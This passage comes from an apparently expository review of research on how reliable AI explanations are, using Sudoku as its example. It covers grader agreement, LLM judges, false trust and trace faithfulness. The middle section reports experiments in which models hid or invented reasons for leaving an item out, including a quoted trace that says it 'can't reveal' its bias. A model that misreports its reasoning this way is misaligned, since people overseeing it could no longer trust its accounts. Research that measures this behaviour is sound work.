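| Total | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

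They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Weighted kappa compares their disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over the nine cells of the table. O is the number of explanations in a cell, and E is the number expected there if each grader had given the same totals of Yes, Maybe and No but assigned them at random. The weight w is the number of steps between the two grades, so it is 0 when they agree, 1 when only one is Maybe, and 2 when one is Yes and the other is No.

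The graders disagree four times, always by one step, so the top sum is 4. For the bottom sum, take the cell where the first grader says Yes and the second says Maybe. The first grader gave 6 Yes grades and the second gave 7 Maybe grades, so chance would put 6 × 7 / 20 = 2.1 explanations there. The four one-step cells add up to 9.1. The two cells that pair a Yes with a No add up to 4.2, which counts double and makes 8.4. The total is 17.5, and

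κ = 1 − 4 / 17.5 = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Some researchers square the number of steps, which would raise the figure here to 0.85, so a study should state which version it used.

If the Sudoku survey's kappa of 0.6 for justification was calculated with linear weights, it would correspond to graders differing by one step on about four or five of the 20 explanations.

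### The same agreement with a much lower kappa

Now suppose the explanations are nearly all bad. Both graders answer No to 15 of them and Maybe to 1. On the other 4, one grader says Maybe and the other says No, with each grader saying Maybe twice. They still agree on 16 out of 20 and never differ by more than one step. But each grader has given 17 No grades and 3 Maybe grades, so the disagreement expected by chance is only 5.1, and kappa falls to 1 − 4 / 5.1 = 0.22.

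A single explanation can change kappa a lot in a sample like this. If both graders had answered No to the one explanation they both called Maybe, they would still have agreed on 16, but kappa would have been −0.11.

The same thing happens with real ratings. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) uses data in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, both answering "yes" for 52 and "no" for 1. Kappa was 0.18. When the paper rebalanced the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", without changing how often the examiners agreed, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) adds that the problem can also arise when only one grader strongly favours a category.

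The low kappa reflects a real problem with the evidence. Two people who answered No to almost everything would agree most of the time even if they hadn't read the explanations, so their agreement is weak evidence that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. But the low kappa doesn't show that they can't. A study can avoid the problem by including more good explanations, and it should publish the full table of grades so that readers can see how the graders used each category.

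Measured agreement also depends on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (2026) compared three language models with an expert consensus on a three-level scale. Each model agreed with the consensus about 51% of the time, but their weighted kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. On Gwet's AC2, which depends less on how evenly graders use the categories, the models scored almost the same, from 0.34 to 0.36. The researchers had converted scores from 1 to 5 into the three levels. When they moved the boundaries, one model's kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.45 and the ranking of the models changed. If a Sudoku survey doesn't define "Maybe", each grader has to decide which explanations belong in that category.

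### What if a grader has to choose one label?

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, had people label the style of models' reasoning. Labeling style seems easier than judging whether the reasoning is sound, but their labels still didn't agree well.

The models' task was to determine whether one statement follows from another, often in cases where formal logic and common sense conflict. One question was whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home." This inference is valid in a standard logic of obligation, but most people would reject it.

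Two annotators independently labelled the reasoning in 34 responses from each of two versions of Qwen3-30B as Formal, Everyday, Mixed or Undetermined. One version is a reasoning model, and the other isn't but can reason step by step when asked. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. Most of the disagreement was between Formal and Mixed.

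The annotators had also recorded three simpler facts about each text: whether it explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. The researchers used a fixed rule to turn these records into new labels. A text with only logical language became Formal, one with only everyday appeals became Everyday, one with both became Conflict, and anything else became Undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only to 0.19 for the other.

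The bottle example shows what the revision changed. The non-reasoning model mentions the rule that "P" implies "P or Q", then rejects the inference because the first statement doesn't support incinerating anything. One annotator called this Everyday and the other Mixed. They may well have noticed the same two elements and differed only on whether a passing mention of logic made the reasoning Mixed, which annotators no longer have to decide under the new rule.

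Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the annotators could identify the signals in the reasoning model's traces but had trouble combining them into one label. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only 34 traces, a few changed labels could produce most of the rise in kappa from 0.29 to 0.48. The new rule also changes how many traces fall into each category, which can change kappa even if the annotators agree no more often, and the analysis doesn't include the raw agreement.

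The rule raises agreement, but it gives the same label to a text that mentions logic only to set it aside and to one that doesn't settle on either of two standards. A careful reader might want to separate these cases.

The result suggests that graders of puzzle explanations should be asked narrow questions. A grader who is asked "Does this justify the solution?" has to weigh false statements, missing steps and irrelevant ones all at once. Two graders are more likely to agree on whether the explanation contains a false statement about the grid, and on whether it includes the facts that determine the cell. The researcher can then combine the answers using a published rule, and anyone who disagrees with the rule can apply another.

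### A judge that already knows the contradiction

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to grade explanations of logic puzzles and gave the judge part of the answer. Each of the 2,100 puzzles describes a situation and lists conditions, and the solver must decide whether all the conditions can hold at once.

One of the paper's examples involves three musicians. Put into words, its conditions are:

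1. Carol performs in rock.
2. Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does.
3. Alice does not perform in jazz.
4. Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

These can't all be true. Carol performs in rock, so by condition 4 Bob performs in jazz. Condition 2 then requires Alice to perform in jazz, but condition 3 rules that out.

Real puzzles in the set have about 20 conditions on average, and the contradiction may depend on only some of them. A solver can find a minimal set of conflicting conditions, called an unsatisfiable core. The judge, GPT-4o, received the puzzle, the model's reasoning and the known cause of the contradiction. It had to decide whether the reasoning captured that cause, even if the reasoning didn't name the core.

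For puzzles that do have a solution, the judge instead read the model's proposed arrangement from its reasoning and checked it against every condition, so a lucky guess would pass.

Wei and colleagues call the graded text a reasoning trace, but their prompt asks models to give a valid arrangement or explain why none exists. OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw trace, so for that model at least, the judge must have been reading an explanation.

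The judge graded a model's reasoning only when its yes-or-no answer was right. The table shows the five models the researchers studied this way:

| Model | Solvable: right answer | Solvable: reasoning accepted | Impossible: right answer | Impossible: reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 51.9% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.1% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 71.1% |
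| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

If all the percentages are shares of the same puzzles, as the paper's comparisons imply, the judge accepted 84% to 92% of the explanations for correct "impossible" answers but only 56% to 83% of those for correct "solvable" answers. The researchers conclude that models tend to say a puzzle is solvable without having found a valid arrangement.

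Some of that gap may come from the judge. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found 93% of its verdicts correct. Its main mistake was to read an arrangement incompletely and then reject sound reasoning. The instructions make this mistake more serious because they require the judge to treat anything the text doesn't mention as false.

With 100 examples, the judge's true accuracy could be from about 86% to 97%. The paper gives one figure for both kinds of puzzle, so it's unclear how accurate the judge was on contradictions alone. DeepSeek R1's overall lead over o4-mini, 76.2% to 73.7%, is smaller than the judge's error rate. If the judge made more errors on one model's style than on the other's, the models' order could change.

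Like a single Z3 proof, an answer key can be too narrow, because a puzzle may contain two contradictions while the key lists only one. Under its instructions, the judge should accept any valid contradiction that reflects the actual cause, but a strict judge could still penalize a model for finding the one not listed.

### Why a judge without a key may reward fluent text

Without the key, GPT-4o would have to find the contradiction itself, which it does poorly. When tested on the same benchmark, it recognized that a puzzle was impossible in 54.3% of the easy cases, 27.1% of the medium ones and 18.9% of the hard ones. A judge that can't find the contradiction can't reliably tell a real one from an invented one. It can still check whether the text is orderly, confident and full of words such as "therefore", but a false explanation can be all of these.

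Wei and colleagues didn't run their judge without the key, so they have no direct measure of how much it helped. Other work shows that judges respond to more than correctness. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), judges favour text they generated themselves, and later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. An explanation in the usual style of a language model might therefore get a better grade than a person's awkward one, even if both make the same argument.

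Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily fix this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judge models correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both also gave higher scores on average than people did. Two judges with similar training can share a bias, and readers can then mistake their agreement for evidence that the scores are accurate.

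### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

People who can't check an answer may also be swayed by a fluent explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. The problems weren't logic puzzles, and participants judged the answers rather than the quality of the explanations.

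The researchers recruited high-school graduates, who knew the subjects but would struggle to solve the problems. They divided them into five groups, with 25 people planned for each. Everyone saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

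| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing. According to its introduction, both significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone.

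The table doesn't support the claim about false trust. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only answers. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right from wrong when they saw only an answer, which would mean the explanations helped.

False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of right answers by about 14, so a larger share of the accepted answers was right. Showing people the trace hardly changed how often they accepted wrong answers.

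Palod and colleagues also say that showing both sides was the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. But people shown the summary also did both, by a smaller margin. Showing both sides still had the best figures for wrong answers and false trust, so the idea deserves another test.

All of these differences are uncertain, and the results section reports no significance tests. The percentages for the answer-only group fit 24 people, not 25, which means the group accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers. The group that saw arguments for the answer accepted 58 of 100. That gap could easily be chance. Even the rise in overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0% falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance, before accounting for each person having made eight judgements.

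The researchers asked people whether each text had helped them understand how the AI, R1, reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the explanations arguing for the answer, but for only 56.5% of R1's traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations from the question and the answer, without R1's trace. It was instructed to explain why the answer was correct even when it wasn't. So readers were most satisfied with an account of R1's reasoning from a model that hadn't been given that reasoning. A survey that asks people whether an explanation shows how a model solved a puzzle could likewise favor explanations that aren't based on the model's reasoning.

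### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Graders who are given the trace may still not understand it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

Researchers used traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 grade-school maths problems. To find which sentences influenced later ones, they removed one sentence from a trace, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, it depended on the removed one. They ran the models at temperature 0, so random variation shouldn't explain the changes.

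Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions. For each, they saw part of a reasoning trace and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced the last sentence. As a hint, they could see the start of the new sentence the model wrote when the influential sentence was removed. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a measurable difference.

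In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the last sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started planning what to find instead of stating the distance. An obvious but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem and gives the distance.

This example also shows the limits of the test. The distance was in the original problem, so the model could still find it there after losing the sentence that repeated it. Someone who picked that sentence had identified a good reason for the statement, but not the sentence whose removal changed the model's next words. On Qwen3's traces, people scored only 20.9%, below the rate for guessing, which suggests that they relied on a sensible but misleading clue. The result is therefore evidence that graders are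 poor at judging what influenced a model, but it is much weaker evidence about their ability to judge whether an argument is sound.

It also shows that readers can agree on a wrong answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, far more agreement than chance would produce, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Levy and colleagues could discover this only because they had a standard other than the readers' opinions.

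### Which safeguards would help?

Grading with an answer key has the strongest evidence of reliability. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, although the task required no special legal expertise, according to the paper. An LLM judge agreed with the human grades 88.3% of the time, wrongly rejecting 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepting only 0.9%. SATBench's judge also tended to reject sound work, so a researcher who uses an LLM judge with a key should have people recheck the rejections first.

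For a Sudoku, the answer key should include the starting digits, the grid at each move and at least one valid reason for every digit placed. Graders should still accept other valid reasons.

In the Hitori study, one annotator assumed that nothing in an incorrect explanation could be relevant. Separate scores for truth and relevance would prevent this confusion. SATBench's instructions could cause the same confusion because they require a single verdict on both logical precision and the absence of irrelevant claims. A rejection therefore doesn't show which fault the judge found.

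Separate scores also show where a grader is unreliable, which a single combined score can hide. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an LLM judge and people graded a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. Agreement between the judge and people (weighted kappa) was 0.40 on whether the answers kept to the source documents, which the judge could see, but only 0.14 on whether the answers were correct. The judge also graded correctness more generously than people did.

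The third safeguard is to use graders who can solve the puzzle. Palod and colleagues asked people whether they could solve each problem before showing them the AI's answer. In all five groups, those who said they knew the solution judged the AI more accurately than those who said they couldn't solve the problem. In the group that saw only the answer, the first were right 80.0% of the time and the second 46.7%.

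However, people who claimed to know the solution also had to write down their own answer first. Having an answer to compare with the AI's may have protected them as much as their knowledge did. A puzzle study could likewise have graders work out why a digit belongs in a cell before they read the model's reason. They could then more easily notice a false claim or a missing step. But this probably wouldn't help them judge how the model found the digit, since Levy's readers could presumably do the grade-school sums and still couldn't tell which sentences had mattered.

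Researchers could also test their graders by mixing in explanations that contain one deliberate mistake. This would measure whether graders are right as well as whether they agree.

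## What is known about explanations that are irrelevant to the solution?

An explanation can be irrelevant in two ways. It may have nothing to do with the digit it is meant to justify, which a reader can usually see by checking it against the grid. Or it may give a good reason that the model didn't use to find the digit, which a reader can't tell without knowing how the model got its answer.

No published study seems to have counted either sort of irrelevant explanation for solved puzzles. The common claims about irrelevant Sudoku explanations rest on a few anecdotes and a misread survey. The best numbers come from an experiment in which models listed scientists, drinks companies and novels.

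### Four kinds of irrelevance

Take the 2 at row 4, column 1 in the Sudoku from the first section. An explanation of that digit could miss the point in four ways:

| Kind | Invented example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the rules | "Each digit appears once in every row, column and box, so this is 2." | Reported, never counted |
| Asserting false facts | "Row 4 already has 3 and 4 as well as 1, 5 and 6, so this is 2." | Reported for Sudoku, rated for Hitori |
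| Leaving the subject | A weather forecast | One reported incident |
| Giving a reason that played no part | "Row 4 has 1, 5 and 6, and column 1 has 3 and 4, so this is 2," after a trace that only guessed the 2 | Counted, but not on puzzles |

Rule recital is easy for a program to detect, because such an explanation mentions none of the digits already in the grid.

False facts are a borderline case, and the Hitori annotators disagreed about whether a false statement can be relevant.

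### Where the anecdotes come from

Two stories about the Boulder group's tests are widely repeated. In one, a model ruled out a 2 by claiming that the row already had one, when it didn't. In the other, an AI tool answered a question about Sudoku with a weather forecast. Both appear in a University of Colorado Boulder press release from 28 July 2025, *Researchers test the trustworthiness of AI—by playing sudoku*, which doesn't say how often either error occurred. News articles that repeat the stories are therefore not independent evidence that such errors are common.

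The weather forecast came from later tests, not from the survey. Fabio Somenzi, one of the researchers, told Reed that it happened while he and Trivedi were testing the model the article calls "o4". Somenzi describes a single reply, although Reed's introduction says that models "started talking about the weather". It is the article's only example of a "completely irrelevant" explanation.

The forecast was for Denver, the nearest big city to Boulder, so the chat product may have used the researchers' location or looked up local information. If it did, the failure may be better evidence about the product than about how the model explains puzzles. Somenzi also doesn't specify whether the question asked for an explanation.

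The false 2 is more informative because a Sudoku explanation could easily contain many mistakes of that kind. Maiya and colleagues promised to release their data and code. If the release includes the explanations, readers could still calculate a rate.

### Were 95% of the explanations irrelevant?

Sudoku Guru's *AI solves Sudoku but cannot explain how*, an article on a puzzle website, claims that the model could explain its choice of digit in only 5% of cases and "merely listed Sudoku rules" in the rest. That would make 95% of the explanations irrelevant.

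The survey doesn't support this. Raters judged whether an explanation justified the solution, and more than half of their answers were "Maybe". An explanation that only listed the rules should have received a "No". "No" answers made up 42.5% of the ratings, and some of them may have been given for wrong grids, false claims or missing steps rather than for irrelevance.

The paper's summary of the evaluators' comments doesn't mention models reciting the rules. The article's claim may come from the paper's statement that o1-preview "rarely justified" its correct placements, but a model can also fail to justify a digit by giving it without explanation or with an incomplete argument.

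### Inserting a reason into the trace

To show that a model's stated reason played no part in its answer, a researcher needs to know what did influence it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (first released in March 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues made this possible by writing part of the model's reasoning trace themselves.

The researchers used 50 requests for ranked lists, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each request had one item that models almost always included, in this case Albert Einstein. They ran three open models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, 100 times on each request. Without interference, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of each model's lists.

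They then ran the requests again, but inserted into the trace a reason for leaving out the item and had the model continue from there. The extreme reason was that the model hated humans and Einstein was human. The plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item wasn't in the list.

An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20B, counted a reply as disclosure only if the reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The judge's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 sampled replies.

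| Model | Extreme reason: item still listed | Extreme reason: disclosed | Plausible reason: item still listed | Plausible reason: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly had an effect, since the expected item disappeared from most lists. But the models seldom mentioned the extreme reasons when asked, and the abstract's figure of more than 90% non-disclosure applies only to those reasons. The three models disclosed plausible reasons about 40% of the time on average, and Qwen3-235B did so in most cases.

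The results for plausible reasons are probably a better guide to puzzles, because a trace about a Sudoku rarely contains anything a model would have been trained not to repeat. Hao and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of training as the cause of low disclosure. They tested a milder version in which the model didn't "really like humans", and another in which it wanted to deceive people. Disclosure stayed between about 3% and 20% in both. But a model may also have learned not to express a wish to deceive people, and a model that acted on that wish would naturally give a false reason. These variants show that low disclosure didn't depend on the hateful wording, but they don't show that models would be as unlikely to disclose a harmless reason.

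The remaining replies included both invented reasons and evasive answers. The judge could label a reply "evasive" if it gave no clear cause, for example if it said that there are many great scientists. Hao and colleagues report the rate of disclosure but not how many of the other replies were evasive and how many were fabricated, so the share that gave a specific but irrelevant reason is unknown.

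A reply labelled as fabricated may still contain some of the trace's real reasoning. In one printed conversation, DeepSeek-R1's trace contains the inserted hatred of humans, followed by reasoning about which scientists would give the list a good mix of fields. The model's later explanation mentions diversity of fields, which appeared in the trace as a reason for choosing the others, but omits the decisive reason for dropping Einstein. It also includes the claim that Einstein's main work came very early in the century, although the request was for scientists of that century.

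### Did the models still have the trace?

Hao and colleagues appended the question about the missing item to each conversation as a new turn, after the model had given its list. Many chat systems have dropped the trace by then, as the first section described, and Hao and colleagues don't say whether their conversations still included it.

If the trace was gone when the model was asked why Einstein was missing from its list, that would explain the low disclosure rates. The model would see only the request, the list and the question, none of which mentions the inserted reason. It could only infer a likely reason from the list, much as another person would, so its answer would be a bad guess about its own past rather than concealment.

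If the trace was still available, the model had access to the reason but wrote something else. Concealment is then a fairer description, although the model might also have missed the relevant sentence or given it little weight.

The printed conversation is good evidence that the trace was available in at least some cases. DeepSeek-R1's second trace gives "personal resentment toward humanity" as the reason it had excluded Einstein, and adds, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." The visible list contained no hint of this, so the model must have had access to the first trace.

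The disclosure rates also suggest that the trace was available. A model that no longer had the trace would be unlikely to guess that it had left out Einstein because it hated humans, but Qwen3-235B gave reasons like this in 17.9% of its replies. Qwen3-8B averaged only 1%, but it gave such reasons in 24 of 100 replies to one request, which seems too many to attribute to errors by the judge. If the researchers built all the conversations in the same way, the trace was probably available throughout the main experiment.

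The evidence from plausible reasons is weaker because a model could guess some of them. For example, the inserted reason for leaving out Coca-Cola was its link with unhealthy sugar consumption, and a model asked why Coca-Cola was missing might suggest this without having seen the trace. Qwen3-235B's disclosure rate varied from 16% to 99% between requests, and some of this could reflect how easy each reason was to guess.

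The July 2026 version of the paper added two checks, but neither settles whether the models had access to their traces. In one, the researchers inserted a good factual reason for an omission, such as Isaac Newton having lived too early to be a 20th-century scientist. All three models gave the inserted reason more than 95% of the time. This shows the judge can recognise a disclosure, but a model could give the same answer without its trace, from general knowledge of when Newton lived.

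In the other check, the researchers inserted nothing and asked the models why they *had* mentioned the expected item. Between 96% and 98% of the explanations were consistent with at least one reason in the trace. Here too, a model that no longer had the trace could say that Einstein developed relativity, and this would probably match a reason in the trace. The researchers take these results as evidence that explanations don't generally diverge from traces. That is true only in a weak sense, because an explanation passes if it shares even one obvious reason with the trace.

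In the printed conversation, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) also stated that DeepSeek-R1's thinking was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. This could easily encourage the model to withhold its reasons. The description of the main experiment doesn't mention such an instruction, so the remark about not revealing the bias may not be typical.

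In a related example, the researchers put an extreme reason for leaving out Abraham Lincoln in the system prompt instead of the trace. System prompts normally remain in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 should still have had access to the reason, but it explained the omission by its choice of historical criteria. When the same text was in the user's message, the model said that it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to. This suggests that access to a reason isn't enough for a model to report it, but each result is from a single conversation.

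The researchers also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity just before it began its explanation. They measured how strongly this activity pointed in a direction associated with sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. The average was −0.29 when the model went on to disclose the reason and +0.25 when it didn't.

That doesn't show that the model had the reason and withheld it. A 1% disclosure rate is about 50 of Qwen3-8B's 5,000 replies to extreme reasons, and as many as 24 of those came from one request, so the difference might partly reflect the subject of that request.

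The researchers could have run a simple control by deleting the trace from half of the conversations before asking the question. The disclosure rate without the trace would show how often models guess the reason, and any increase with the trace present would show how much they use the trace.

### Had the item really been left out?

Asking a model why Einstein is missing from its list makes sense only if the list omits him. Hao and colleagues give two descriptions of when they asked this question. In their method section, they write that they asked it when the model had omitted the expected item. In their account of the experiment, they write that they asked it after all 30,000 lists produced with an inserted reason, and their disclosure table also refers to 100 samples for every request.

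If every list was used, some of the questions wrongly assumed that the expected item was missing, because DeepSeek-R1 still included it in 43.6% of its lists after a plausible reason. In those cases the model would naturally reply that the item *is* in the list. The judge would presumably not count that as disclosure, so the model would be marked down for failing to explain an omission it hadn't made.

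The published figures allow a limit on the size of this effect. If h is the share of lists that still included the item and d is the reported disclosure rate, the rate among lists that left it out can be at most

d / (1 − h)

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons could rise from 35.3% to about 63% (0.353 / 0.564). For Qwen3-235B, the rate could rise from 70.9% to 76%, and for Qwen3-8B from 14.2% to 16%.

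The correction barely affects extreme reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate could rise from 5.1% to about 7% and Qwen3-235B's from 17.9% to just over 19%, while Qwen3-8B's would stay near 1%. The finding that models rarely disclose extreme reasons therefore holds with or without the correction, but the comparison between models on plausible reasons may change.

These limits depend on the share of lists that kept the item, which the paper also reports inconsistently. For Qwen3-8B and plausible reasons, an appendix gives a median drop of 58 percentage points across 46 requests. That would mean the item remained in roughly 40% or more of the lists for half of those requests, which is incompatible with the overall average of 13.9% in the main results. If the appendix is right, Qwen3-8B's disclosure rate could also need a larger correction.

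It also isn't always obvious whether an item is missing. In the printed conversation, DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein out of its top five but named him as an honourable mention. A program searching the reply for his name would count him as included, but a person reading the top five would not.

### Moving the test to a Sudoku

Ranked lists suit this experiment because they have no single correct answer, so Einstein's absence from a list shows that the inserted reason had an effect. An ordinary Sudoku is harder to use because if a researcher inserts a sound reason for the right digit, the model would probably have found that digit without it.

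The researcher could instead insert a false reason for a wrong digit. In the Sudoku from the first section, the starting digits allow only 3 or 6 in row 2, column 4, and the right answer is 3. The inserted text could be "Column 4 already has a 3, so this cell is 6." A program can confirm that the reason is false, because column 4 starts with only a 2 and a 5.

It would be best to ask the model for only that cell, because a model completing the whole grid would run into a contradiction and might correct the 6. If the model answers 6, the researcher can ask how it found the digit. No sound explanation exists, so a program could sort the replies into those that repeat the inserted claim, those that make a different false claim and those that only recite the rules.

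A Sudoku with two solutions would be closer to the original experiment. If the researcher removes the 3 from the top-left corner of the same puzzle, exactly two solutions remain, and they differ in four cells:

| Cell | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 1, column 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Row 2, column 4 | 3 | 6 |

The researcher could now insert "Both 3 and 6 fit in the corner, and I prefer larger digits, so I'll use 6." After the model completed the grid, the researcher would ask why it put a 6 in the corner. An accurate explanation would mention the preference. If the model instead claims to have deduced the 6, its argument must be unsound, because a valid grid exists with a 3 there. The ranked lists can't be checked this way, because a program can't prove that diversity of fields is a bad reason to leave out Einstein.

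The model would sometimes put a 6 in the corner without the inserted reason. Suppose it does so in 30% of ordinary runs and 90% of runs with the insertion. The insertion then accounts for about two thirds of the sixes in runs with the insertion, and the model might have written the others anyway. The researcher could reduce this problem by first checking which digit the model usually chooses, then inserting a preference for the other one.

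The researcher should check the corner before asking the question, and exclude any run where it contains a 3. They should then remove the trace from half of the remaining conversations. In a separate group of runs, they could ask for the explanation together with the puzzle.

Varying the inserted reason would also help. A preference for larger digits is harmless, but "I can't work this out, so I'll guess 6" admits a failure. If models that can see the trace reported the preference more often than the guess, that would be evidence that they tend to leave out reasons that make an answer look bad, even for something as minor as a Sudoku.

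## Does the trace show how the model found the answer?

An explanation can repeat every move in the trace and still misreport how the model found the answer, because the model also wrote the trace, which may misreport it too. Suppose the trace and the explanation both derive the missing 4 in the first section's Sudoku from the top-left box. The model's internal computation may have favoured the 4 before either text mentioned the box. The argument would then be sound and the explanation would match the trace, but the model would have found the 4 in some other way.

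Whether the explanation matches the trace and whether the trace affected the answer are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | The trace's reason helped produce the 4 | The trace's reason had no effect on the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation gives the same reason | The reader learns something true about how the model found the 4 | The reader gets a reason that the model wrote down but didn't use |
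| Explanation gives a different reason | The reader gets the wrong history, even if the argument is sound | The explanation may be wrong too, or may happen to describe the real cause |

Comparing a model's explanation with its trace can show whether the two match, but not whether the trace shows how the model found the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal computation while it writes.

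Even a trace that helps to produce the answer may not describe how the model found it. *State over Tokens* compares a model to someone at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write down results but not every calculation, perhaps in a private shorthand. The paper also describes a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each number from the earlier ones. The program needs those earlier numbers to reach 42, but they don't show its formula. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 24 where the first wrote 14, and anyone who took the 24 literally would misunderstand the calculation.

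This argument shows only what is possible. Experiments have to test whether real models use their traces according to the ordinary meaning of the words in them.

### Inserting a false step

Xiong and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, not puzzles. They used 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 88 factual questions from the MMLU benchmark. For their main results, they gave every model the same traces, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

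In the first test, researchers inserted a false step into a trace and had the model finish the trace. The step restated the answer options, either moving each option to the next letter or adding a mistake to the option the original trace had chosen. It came at the start, middle or end of the trace and was worded either as ordinary reasoning or as a second look at the question.

A language model then judged whether the tested model had openly corrected the false step or followed it. Write ANS(T) for the conclusion of the original trace, ANS(T′) for the conclusion of the altered one, and φ for the change that the false step should cause. If every option moves by one letter, φ turns A into B. The altered trace passes if

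ANS(T′) = ANS(T), when the model corrected the step

ANS(T′) = φ(ANS(T)), when the model followed the step

The models' average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU. Traces failed more often when the model had apparently accepted the false step than when it had corrected it. When the researchers moved the options in GPQA questions, QwQ-32B passed 69% of the time if the step was worded as a second look and 40% if it was worded as ordinary reasoning.

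Ignoring a false step can be sensible. The original question was still in the prompt, so a model could read the correct options there. But its trace then contained a step that it had neither rejected nor used, and a reader couldn't have told that step from the others. The main weakness of the test is that the researchers wrote the false step, and a model may rely more on steps it wrote itself.

### Changing the conclusion

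The second test changes the end of the trace. In one version, the researchers add a sentence announcing a different answer. In the other, GPT-4o-mini writes an argument for it. The model then answers once with an explanation G and once without (G = ∅). Using the notation from the first section, with T′ for the altered trace, the two measures are

draft reliance = 1 if M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅), otherwise 0

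draft-answer consistency = 1 if ANS(M(x, T′)) = ANS(T′), otherwise 0

"Draft" is the researchers' word for a trace. Draft reliance tests whether writing the explanation leaves the answer unchanged, and consistency tests whether the answer agrees with the trace's new conclusion. These are the GPQA averages for all three measures, where the names beginning with R1 are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output:

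| Model | Inserted step: passed | Draft reliance | Draft-answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 45.5% | 48.7% | 39.7% |
| R1-8B | 46.1% | 68.2% | 43.5% |
| R1-14B | 55.0% | 71.2% | 46.4% |
| R1-32B | 57.8% | 67.1% | 40.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 83.8% | 19.5% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9% | 66.8% | 29.9% |
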